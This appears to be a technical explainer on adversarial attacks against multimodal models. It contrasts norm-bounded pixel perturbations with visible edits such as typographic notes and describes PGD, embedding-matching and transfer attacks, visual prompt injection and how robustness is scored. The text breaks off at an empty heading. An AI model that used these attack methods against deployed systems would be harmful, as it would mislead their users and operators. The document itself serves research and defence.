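# Perturbation Budgets and Visible Manipulation: Two Threat Models for Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Models

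## Adversarial inputs to models that read images and text

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to its input that makes the model give an answer it should not give. If the model takes in images as well as text, an attacker can change the image, either imperceptibly or visibly. With a photograph of a clock, for example, the attacker can shift the value of every pixel by a tiny, carefully computed amount, so that the picture looks the same to a person but the model reports something other than a clock. Or the attacker can write "taxi" on a sticky note and photograph it beside the clock. A person would see the note and still recognize the clock, but a model may well mistake the clock for a taxi. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such photographs, gives an example in which the model assigns 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock".

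Researchers study the two kinds of change under different rules. For the tiny shifts, they set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to the input. They measure the change with a norm, which expresses the size of many changes as one number. An attack that stays within the budget is a norm-bounded attack. The sticky note is a visible manipulation, an edit that a person can see. For visible manipulations, the rules usually limit the kind of edit but not the size of the pixel changes.

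### From pixels to an answer

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. A vision-language model takes images and text together. Its vision encoder first turns the image's numbers into vectors that the rest of the model uses. In many models the encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, adds a marker of the square's position, and runs the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from the others. The numbers in the name of one widely used encoder, ViT-L-14-336, are the widths in pixels of each square and of the whole image, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 squares. Researchers call these squares patches, but they also use that word for something an attacker sticks onto a scene.

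What happens to the vectors afterwards depends on the family of model. CLIP, which the company OpenAI announced in 2021, only matches images with texts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, with one encoder for images and another for text, both of which deliver their vectors into a single shared embedding space. For a batch of N pairs, training pushes up the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and pushes down that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP therefore needs no fixed list of categories. Whoever uses it writes down some candidate labels $t_1, \dots, t_K$, and the prediction for an image $x$ is the label whose vector points most nearly the same way:

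$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x),\, E_{\text{txt}}(t_k)\big)$$

Models that answer in text end with a language model. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, describe these models as a chain of encoder, projector and decoder. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words, so the language model receives the image as a sequence of visual tokens alongside the tokens of the question. It then generates its reply one token at a time. In the original LLaVA, an openly available model of this kind, the projector is a linear layer and the language model is Vicuna.

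To test a matching model, Westerhoff and colleagues give it the photograph of the clock and the labels "clock" and "taxi", then check which label is nearer. To test an answering model, they ask what the picture depicts, offer the same labels as options (a) and (b), and tell it to reply with the letter alone. Outside such a test, a matching model can still err only by preferring a wrong label, but an answering model can produce any text. An attacker may therefore try to make it produce a whole sentence, or content that its developers trained it to refuse.

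The two families share components, though. All the LLaVA models in the sticky-note comparison use a vision encoder that OpenAI trained for CLIP, and Westerhoff and colleagues trace the LLaVA models' errors partly to it. But in the same tests, pairing the encoder with larger language models reduced the effect of the notes.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who applied it to images with an imperceptible perturbation that changes a network's prediction. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

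$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it. For every network and sample they studied, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

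That definition requires the perturbation to be small, and many writers have kept this requirement. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small perturbation of a real one. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "adversarial attacks" for imperceptible perturbations. Read strictly, this wording excludes the clock with the sticky note, however reliably it fools the model. Others use a broader definition. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) lists norm-based perturbations, rotations and warps, colour changes and small localised patches as attacks on images. The broader definition makes comparison easier. An adversarial example is then any input that someone has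 chosen in order to make the model fail, and the limits on that choice should be stated separately, in the threat model.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which inputs the attacker may change and how. Write $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the set of inputs that the rules allow the attacker to substitute for $x$, $F$ for the model and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and the attacker looks for the allowed input that drives the output furthest from the truth. In a targeted attack the attacker has picked the wrong answer beforehand and tries to bring the output as close to it as possible:

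$$\text{untargeted:} \;\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L\big(F(x'),\, y_{\text{true}}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:} \;\; \min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L\big(F(x'),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give both objectives with a norm limit where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ stands here. With the general set in its place, the same two lines cover the sticky note. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, while the reverse fails as soon as there are more than two possible answers. (In the clock test there are only two, so a model that errs at all errs in the way the note suggests.)

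Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model's weights and gradients. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise or lower the loss, and methods such as projected gradient descent follow it step by step. An attacker without that access can send inputs to the model and adjust them based on its outputs, which requires only query access. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the attack on models they can inspect and then uses it on one they can't. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a relatively large fraction of the examples they computed for one network also fooled others with different architectures or training data.

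Partial, or gray-box, knowledge falls between full access and no access. It matters for answering models because developers assemble them from parts. An attacker who knows that a system uses a public CLIP encoder can study that encoder freely. Dai and colleagues observe that most attacks on answering models target the encoder or the projector rather than the language model. Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume no access to the model's internals, 16 assume full access, 4 assume partial access, and 9 mix these levels.

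Norm-bounded attacks and visible manipulations differ in the changes they permit but can be the same in every other respect. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made a printed sticker that causes a classifier to label whatever the camera sees as a "toaster". They computed this targeted attack in a white-box version, on the models it was meant to fool, and in a transfer version, on four models for use against a fifth. *PatchCleanser* (2021) also lists a later patch attack that works without access to the model's internals. Comparing a norm-bounded attacker who has the model's weights with an attacker who makes visible changes using only a pen therefore varies both the permitted changes and the access to the model. This is an easy mistake to make because attacks that use written words need so little. OpenAI remarked that its own handwritten-note attacks on CLIP require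 only pen and paper.

### Two sets of allowed inputs

For a norm-bounded attack, the allowed inputs are all images within a fixed distance of the original:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x) = \{\, x + \delta \;:\; \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n \,\}$$

The subscript $p$ names the norm. With $p = \infty$, the most familiar choice, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every value in the image as long as none changes by more than ε. With $p = 2$, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and with $p = 0$, it limits the number of values that change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for choosing $p = \infty$. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier should not treat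 two images differently when all their pixel values differ by less than that. The paper's best-known example uses an ε of .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels to its own scale.

A visible manipulation needs another description. Let $m$ be a mask, an array with 1 wherever the edit covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and let $c$ be the new content:

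$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{vis}}(x) = \{\, (1-m)\odot x \,+\, m \odot c \;:\; m \in \mathcal{M},\;\; c \in \mathcal{C} \,\}$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes element-wise multiplication, so the original is kept outside the mask and replaced by the new content inside it. $\mathcal{M}$ specifies the permitted places and areas, and $\mathcal{C}$ the permitted content. No term measures how far $c$ is from the content it replaces. An adversarial patch is a confined region whose pixels the attacker optimises without a limit on how far each may change, so $\mathcal{C}$ contains every valid colouring of the region. For the note beside the clock, $\mathcal{C}$ contains only pictures of handwriting on coloured paper. This set is much smaller, and the attacker can choose from it without computing anything. The formula idealises physical attacks, in which the attacker edits a scene and a camera produces the pixels.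 A real note also casts a shadow, and its printed or inked colours look different under different lighting.

Of the sets of altered images allowed by perturbation budgets and by visible manipulation, neither contains the other. Placing pale paper on a dark desk changes pixel values by a large part of their full range, far more than any budget meant to keep changes unnoticeable would allow. A faint change spread over an entire photograph can fit such a budget, but it alters pixels outside any mask that covers only a corner.

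A change can be both visible and within a budget, because visibility depends on what a person sees, while a budget is a numerical limit. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = .25, which lets every pixel move a quarter of the way from black to white. They defended this budget on the ground that people could still read the digits easily, which does not mean that people could not see the change. A plainly visible object can also have its own budget. Brown and colleagues describe camouflaged patches that must stay within ε of a chosen starting picture. This limits how far the patch can differ from its disguise, not how much it changes the scene. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined a mask with a penalty on the norm of the change to produce black and white stickers for a stop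 sign. They wanted the stickers to be "visible, but inconspicuous", like the graffiti drivers ignore. A physical attack can also be hard to see. The dotted sticker in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) leaves the photographed object untouched and is inconspicuous to someone looking through the camera. The rule that limits the attacker is therefore a more reliable way to tell the two threat models apart than the look of the resulting picture.

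### What the image adds to the text

Text-only language models also have adversarial inputs, but text is discrete, and there is no word one hundredth of the way from "clock" to "taxi". Attacks on text therefore search for characters, words or phrases to swap, whereas pixel values move in steps so fine that an attacker can treat them as continuous and follow the gradient directly. A model that accepts images can be attacked through them as well as through text. Researchers have focused heavily on visual inputs, with 58 of the 65 works in the table by Jain and colleagues involving images or video. The table counts peer-reviewed papers, so it doesn't measure how often anyone attacks deployed systems this way.

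The model can also read text in images. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learned to do this, among many other tasks, from matching pictures with captions. A typographic attack exploits this ability by placing readable text in an image so that the model responds to the text instead of what the picture shows. Dai and colleagues say that such attacks do not occur in models with a single kind of input. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes CLIP's weakness to its reliance on text as the training signal.

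However, CLIP's image vector still represents the object as well as the written text. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), an image of a stingray bearing the words "tape player" misled CLIP when the labels were bare names. The error largely went away when the labels included descriptions such as a stingray with the words "tape player" written on it, so the wording of the labels determined whether CLIP identified the object correctly. This remedy is limited because whoever writes the labels has to guess the attacker's word.

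Words in an image can cause a model to mislabel an object, and in a model that answers in text, they can also act as instructions. Visual prompt injection is the use of text or pixels in an image that the model treats as an instruction from its user. Either threat model can describe it, because the attacker can write the instruction legibly or encode it in a perturbation that nobody can read.

### Where the two lines of work came from

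Szegedy and colleagues described attacks using small perturbations in 2013, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method and a max-norm limit on the perturbation. In 2016, other researchers showed that such images could still fool models after being printed and photographed, and that specially printed eyeglass frames could fool face recognition. Attacks with openly visible changes followed in 2017. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign, although a separate group soon reported that these signs did not fool the object detectors then in use. Brown and colleagues placed a sticker designed to be classified as a toaster on a table next to a banana, and a network that had been 97% confident of the banana became 99% confident of a toaster. Attacks using text on objects began with CLIP. Alec Radford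 noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested the attack, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), and OpenAI named it the typographic attack in the accompanying post. The news site The Decoder described the best-known example, in which CLIP takes an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod. By May 2026, research on the attack had extended to robotics. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines printed words placed in the scene in front of household robots that rely on CLIP to pick out objects.

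## How an attack within a perturbation budget is computed

A norm-bounded attack defines a set of allowed images, $\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x)$, and the attacker has to find a harmful one among them. There are too many to try them all. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture (32 × 32 pixels) can take 17 settings, there are $17^{3072}$ candidates. Attackers therefore use the model's gradients to guide the search, and the choice of norm affects which moves the search can make.

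### Three ways to measure a change

Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the $n$ values of an image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three measures as the widely used ones:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{\,i : \delta_i \neq 0\,\} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i} \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

An L0 budget of 10 lets an attacker change up to ten values by any amount within the allowed range, so the changes can be conspicuous where they occur. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than values, and a pixel counts once if any of its three colour values has changed.

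Under an L2 budget, an attacker can make a large change in one place or small changes in many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. With that budget, an attacker could shift a single colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values in an image by about 0.9% of their range.

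Under the L∞ norm, each value in the image can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The L∞ budget in the same ranking is about 0.031 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who changes every value by that amount produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Interpreting ε therefore requires knowing the norm and the number of values in the image.

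Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. They adopted them because earlier work had.

### Projected gradient descent on one pixel

Most papers write an L∞ budget as a fraction of 255, because an 8-bit image stores values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some authors leave out the denominator and write ε = 8. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) does this for CIFAR-10, but gives its budget for handwritten digits as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 76.5/255.

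Their standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an untargeted attack with an L∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Start from a random image inside the allowed set.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, set it to the nearest value within the budget. This is the projection.
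5. If a value has left the range of valid pixel values, clip it to the end of that range. Then go back to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and clipping together:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x)}\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L\big(F(x^{(k)}),\, y_{\text{true}}\big) \Big)$$

In a targeted attack, $y_{\text{target}}$ replaces $y_{\text{true}}$ and the plus sign becomes a minus.

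Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on CIFAR-10. With these settings, the random start might move the pixel value in the earlier example from 120 to 125.

| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 127 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | − | 126 | 126 |

The second step overshoots the limit, and the projection brings the value back to 128. In the third step the gradient has changed sign, which can happen because all the other values have moved too, and the effect of one value on the loss depends on the rest. Clipping makes no difference here, but it would for an original value of 250, whose budget runs up to 258 although the highest valid value is 255. Rounding the result to save it as an ordinary image also keeps the value within the limits, because they are whole numbers.

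An L∞ attack uses the gradient's sign because the norm limits each value separately. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. The attacker therefore increases the loss most by moving every value a full step in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient. Under L2, the values share one limit, so the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds that limit.

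The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image, so with a budget of 8, a pixel value of 120 changes to 112 or 128. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) extended this to many steps of one level each, and its rule of thumb for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8. The extra steps make the attack more effective. With the budget fixed at 8, one network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks correctly classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 test images after the single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% after twenty.

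PGD searches the allowed set but is not guaranteed to find the image in it that most increases the model's loss. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From these results on particular networks, they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read marked ballots, includes a case in which the search failed. One network's measured robustness was 0 at ε = 64/255 but .453 at 255/255. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so the attack at 255/255 must have missed adversarial images that were available to it.

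### Matching an output or matching an embedding

PGD needs a loss to follow, and for a model that answers in text there are two main candidates. The first scores the reply itself. The attacker chooses a text $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and looks for the image that makes it most likely, given the question $q$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P\big(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1},\; x+\delta,\; q\big)$$

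*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) uses a loss of this kind, the negative log-probability of a target text. To compute its gradient directly, the attacker has to work backwards from the reply through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder to the pixels. This method lets the attacker aim at an exact sentence. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls it end-to-end optimisation and notes that it is computationally demanding and usually specific to one model.

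The second loss ignores the reply. The attacker picks a target image, or a caption, and moves the embedding of the altered image towards the embedding of that target:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(E_{\text{img}}(x+\delta),\, E_{\text{img}}(x_{\text{target}})\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x+\delta),\, E_{\text{txt}}(c_{\text{target}})\big)$$

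The caption version needs an encoder such as CLIP's, which shares its embedding space with a text encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses the image version, with the mean squared difference as $D$. In the paper's example, a model describes an altered picture of a military tank as an ambulance. The attacker chose the subject of that description but not its wording.

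For an untargeted attack, Zini and colleagues first add a tiny amount of random noise, then push the embedding away from that of the original image. Without the noise, the squared difference between the two embeddings would start at zero, its minimum, where the gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction.

Embedding matching needs access only to the encoder because the language model gets all its information about the picture from it. An altered picture of a tank can therefore look like an ambulance to the language model if the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for both. If the encoder is public, an attacker can compute the change on a downloaded copy without access to the rest of the system. This also takes little compute because the encoder is a small part of the model. In the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, it held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.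 They put the share at 0.9% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they say has the same encoder as the small Qwen model in their tests.

The argument is weaker when the target uses another encoder, or when the attacker doesn't know which one it uses. Zhang and colleagues note that a change computed on one encoder must also alter the output of the target's encoder, and that this alteration must survive the projector and the language model. They had reason to doubt both. For several models, they marked the fifth of the image squares that mattered most to each model, then divided the number of squares marked for both models in a pair by the number marked for either. The result for a CLIP encoder and the answering model LLaVA was 0.112. Marking a random fifth of the squares for each model would give about 0.11, so by this measure the marked squares overlapped no more than expected by chance.

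Attackers respond by computing the change on several encoders, usually by averaging the losses. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder improves only that encoder's loss. To improve all the losses, the search has to find changes that exploit something the encoders share, which an unseen encoder is more likely to share too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a loss that rewards a high average similarity to a target image and its caption across three public CLIP encoders, and penalises variation in that similarity between encoders. They also crop and resize the image at random during the search so that the change does not depend on one exact framing.

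Attacking several models at once predates answering models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks of a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The untargeted entry attacked eight classifiers together. Neither example isolates the ensemble's contribution. Nie and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, against 36.2% for an earlier attack that used the same three encoders, so the choice of loss and encoder layers evidently matters a great deal too.

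These attacks also differ from standard PGD. Nie and colleagues replace the signed step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value, and then project as usual. The algorithm that Zini and colleagues print subtracts the gradient itself, not its sign. Both changes affect the search but not the set of allowed perturbations. Zhang and colleagues change that set by treating ε as an average over the pixels and giving more of it to regions that match a description of the image. For instance, if half the budget is spread evenly and half in proportion to relevance, a pixel with three times the average relevance may change by 2ε. With an average of 8/255, that pixel could change by 16/255, which a conventional L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids.

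### Why the budget comes before the attack

Suppose there were no limit. An attacker could replace the photograph of a clock with a photograph of a taxi, and "taxi" would be the right answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the general point that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A budget that everyone knows in advance turns it into a claim about a definite quantity, the average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

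$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x)} L\big(F(x'),\, y\big) \Big]$$

This number can be computed in principle, but an exact calculation is usually infeasible, so attacks such as PGD approximate it. The definition still establishes what attackers and defenders should count as a refutation. If defenders claim robustness to changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues write, an attacker trying to refute this must stay below 1.5. A successful attack under some other limit may be important, but it does not refute the defenders' claim.

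An attack can instead search for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. Carlini and Wagner built improved attacks of this type. Their attacks require the target label to outscore every other label by a margin, because otherwise, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, any further slight change might undo the result. This kind of search gives a distance for each image instead of a pass or fail, but somebody still has to decide which distances are small enough to matter.

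That decision assumes that small changes do not alter the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues describe this assumption as the motivation for the usual definition, and Croce and colleagues say that researchers typically choose the allowed set so that everything in it keeps its label. If the assumption holds, the original image's label remains correct after the attack, so nobody has to look at the altered images to score it, which is very convenient when there are thousands of them.

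The presumption fails at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues point out that once each pixel value may change by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can then identify what it showed. They were criticising earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is high enough to be a sign that the attack was weak.

Small changes may preserve the correct answer, but so do many large ones, such as adding a sticky note beside a clock. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend their use because the limits are well defined and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules.

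### Where the usual values come from

Early work set no fixed budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes that Szegedy and colleagues derived no threshold, and infers from their results that they regarded a typical change of up to about 0.1 per pixel value, or about 25 of 255 levels, as small. Goodfellow and colleagues then argued from the precision of 8-bit images, which justifies a limit of at most about one level. The budgets now in use are larger and have other origins.

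The value 16/255 goes back to the NIPS 2017 competition organised by Google Brain, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The organisers set limits between 4/255 and 16/255, so entrants had to prepare for the whole range. The winning targeted attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used a different group of models when the limit was 8/255 or higher. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes competition rules with the same range, chosen to keep the distortions visually imperceptible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) calls 16/255 the "competition distortion bound" and uses it for untargeted attacks, but allows 32/255 for targeted ones.

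The main precedent for 8/255 is the CIFAR-10 work by Mądry and colleagues. Croce and colleagues adopted it for their CIFAR rankings and chose 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, presenting both as thresholds already established in the literature. The smallest of the familiar values, 2/255, is common in work on making CLIP's vision encoder robust, often alongside 4/255. With a budget of 2/255, a pixel value of 120 can move only between 118 and 122.

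Attacks on answering models often use the top of the range when they have to transfer to an unknown model. Nie and colleagues use 16/255 by default, on source images that also come from the NIPS 2017 competition. When they tested 8/255 and 12/255, every attack they compared succeeded less often on average, which gives researchers who need transfer a reason to prefer the larger budget. White-box attackers need it less, but some go higher still. Zini and colleagues report budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or roughly 13, 26 and 51 levels, and call the changes imperceptible. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, however, describes changes to its ballot images as noticeable from 16/255.

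Few papers justify their choice of threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that the default is to pick a threshold without concrete reasons. It found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three large conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one threshold. Using a conventional value makes results comparable with earlier ones, but convention is not evidence that the value suits the images or the people who will look at them.

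### Budgets for sound and text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, the samples of its waveform, so most of the machinery carries over. An attacker can add a small change to each sample, limit it with an L∞ or L2 norm, and use PGD. But a fixed limit on the samples ignores the loudness of the recording. A hiss that disappears behind a shout may be obvious behind a whisper. One remedy is to express the peak of the change relative to the peak of the signal, in decibels:

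$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

A level of −30 dB means the change's peak is about 3% as high as the signal's. A signal-to-noise ratio compares their energy over the whole recording instead of their peaks. Both measures summarise an entire clip in one number, so a change within the limit may still be audible in the pauses between words.

Some attacks on speech recognition have no perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner mention hidden voice commands, which are sounds that software interprets as speech but people do not. They add that these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they do not resemble any original recording.

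Text has no numerical samples to shift slightly, so the simplest budget counts the characters or words that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Like L0, this count doesn't measure the size of each change, and a single edit to text can be drastic. Deleting "not" from "do not open the gate" takes one edit and reverses the instruction. It is therefore much less safe to assume that a small change preserves the correct answer for text than for pixels, so a rule for text may require the attacker to preserve the meaning, in addition to or instead of limiting the number of edits. Carlini and colleagues describe a comparable rule for malware, which allows the altered program to differ a lot from the original as long as it still does its harm.

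Because text is discrete, edits to it are also rarely invisible. The exceptions exploit how computers store and display writing, for example by using letters from another alphabet that look the same. Readers can notice any other edit, and the texts are often short. Questions in VQAv2, a standard test of question answering about images, average 6.21 words according to Fang and colleagues, so replacing one word changes about a sixth of the question.

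The alternative is to measure distance after the model has turned the words into vectors. Fang and colleagues limit changes to the image with an L∞ norm and changes to the text with an L2 norm in this embedding space, which they say keeps the meaning coherent. Vectors can change by small amounts, so gradient methods work again. But the altered vectors may not correspond to any sequence of words. An attacker who can only type into a chat window would have to find real text whose vectors are close to the altered ones, and the nearest such text may fall outside the budget.

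## How attacks within a budget are scored

A single altered image can show that a model can fail, but evaluators must attack many images and count the failures to measure how often it fails under given rules. Failures are easy to count for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, and the hard part is finding a strong enough attack. If the model answers in sentences, evaluators must also decide which sentences count as failures.

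### Robust accuracy and the curve against ε

The standard protocol starts with a random sample of ordinary test images. The evaluator fixes the norm and ε, runs the strongest available attack on each image, and records the share that the model still answers correctly. This share is the robust accuracy. For $N$ images $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and an attack $A$ that returns an allowed image:

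$$\text{robust accuracy}_A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i \,:\, F(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and }\ F(A(x_i)) = y_i \,\}$$

An image that the model gets wrong without any attack also lowers robust accuracy, because an unchanged image is within every budget. Evaluators who run several attacks count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them.

The attack success rate counts the failures instead, but papers differ in what they divide by. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. One attack breaks 30 of the 90, and another breaks 25, including 10 that the first also breaks. Together the attacks break 45 images and leave 45 correct, so robust accuracy is 45%. The first attack alone would have left it at 60%. The success rate is 50% of the images that the model first got right, or 55% of all images if the evaluator also counts the ten that the model got wrong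 before any attack. Zhang and colleagues use the first version for classification and question answering, where a success turns a correct answer into an incorrect one.

Repeating the test at several budgets gives a curve of accuracy against ε. It starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and should stay level or fall as ε grows. Testing at a single budget can mislead because models may rank differently at other budgets. For example, a model trained to withstand changes of 2/255 may beat a rival at that budget and lose to it at 8/255. The curve also shows whether accuracy changes steeply near the chosen ε, in which case a slightly different budget would have given a very different result.

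### Why a better attack can only lower the figure

Robust accuracy is meant to be the share of images on which a model answers correctly under every allowed change. An attack such as PGD can miss a change that would have caused a wrong answer, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on those images. Adding a better attack can lower this figure but cannot raise it.

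In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked the commercial models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one experiment they kept ε at 16/255 and varied only the number of steps in the search. The average success rate was 29.0% after 50 steps, 48.7% after 100, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. If they had stopped at 50 steps, the models would have appeared to resist 71% of the attempts, nearly twice the 37.7% they resisted at 500. The small gain between 300 and 500 steps suggests that this attack was close to its limit, but a different attack might do better.

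*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a common minimum test for classifiers. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so an evaluator cannot weaken them by choosing a bad one. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

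The two PGD versions use different losses because the usual one, cross-entropy, can fail. Its gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is very confident, and multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The predicted labels stay the same, but the attack loses its signal. The alternative loss divides out the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

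Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio stays the same if every score is multiplied by 1,000, and it becomes positive once a wrong label outscores the correct one. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

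A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence. For instance, if a defence rounds pixel values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and still apply it when testing the result. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each, even though the defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

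AutoAttack needs a list of labels and access to the model's scores and gradients. Commercial models that answer in text usually provide neither, so evaluators have to rely on attacks from individual papers and look for signs that these are too weak.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

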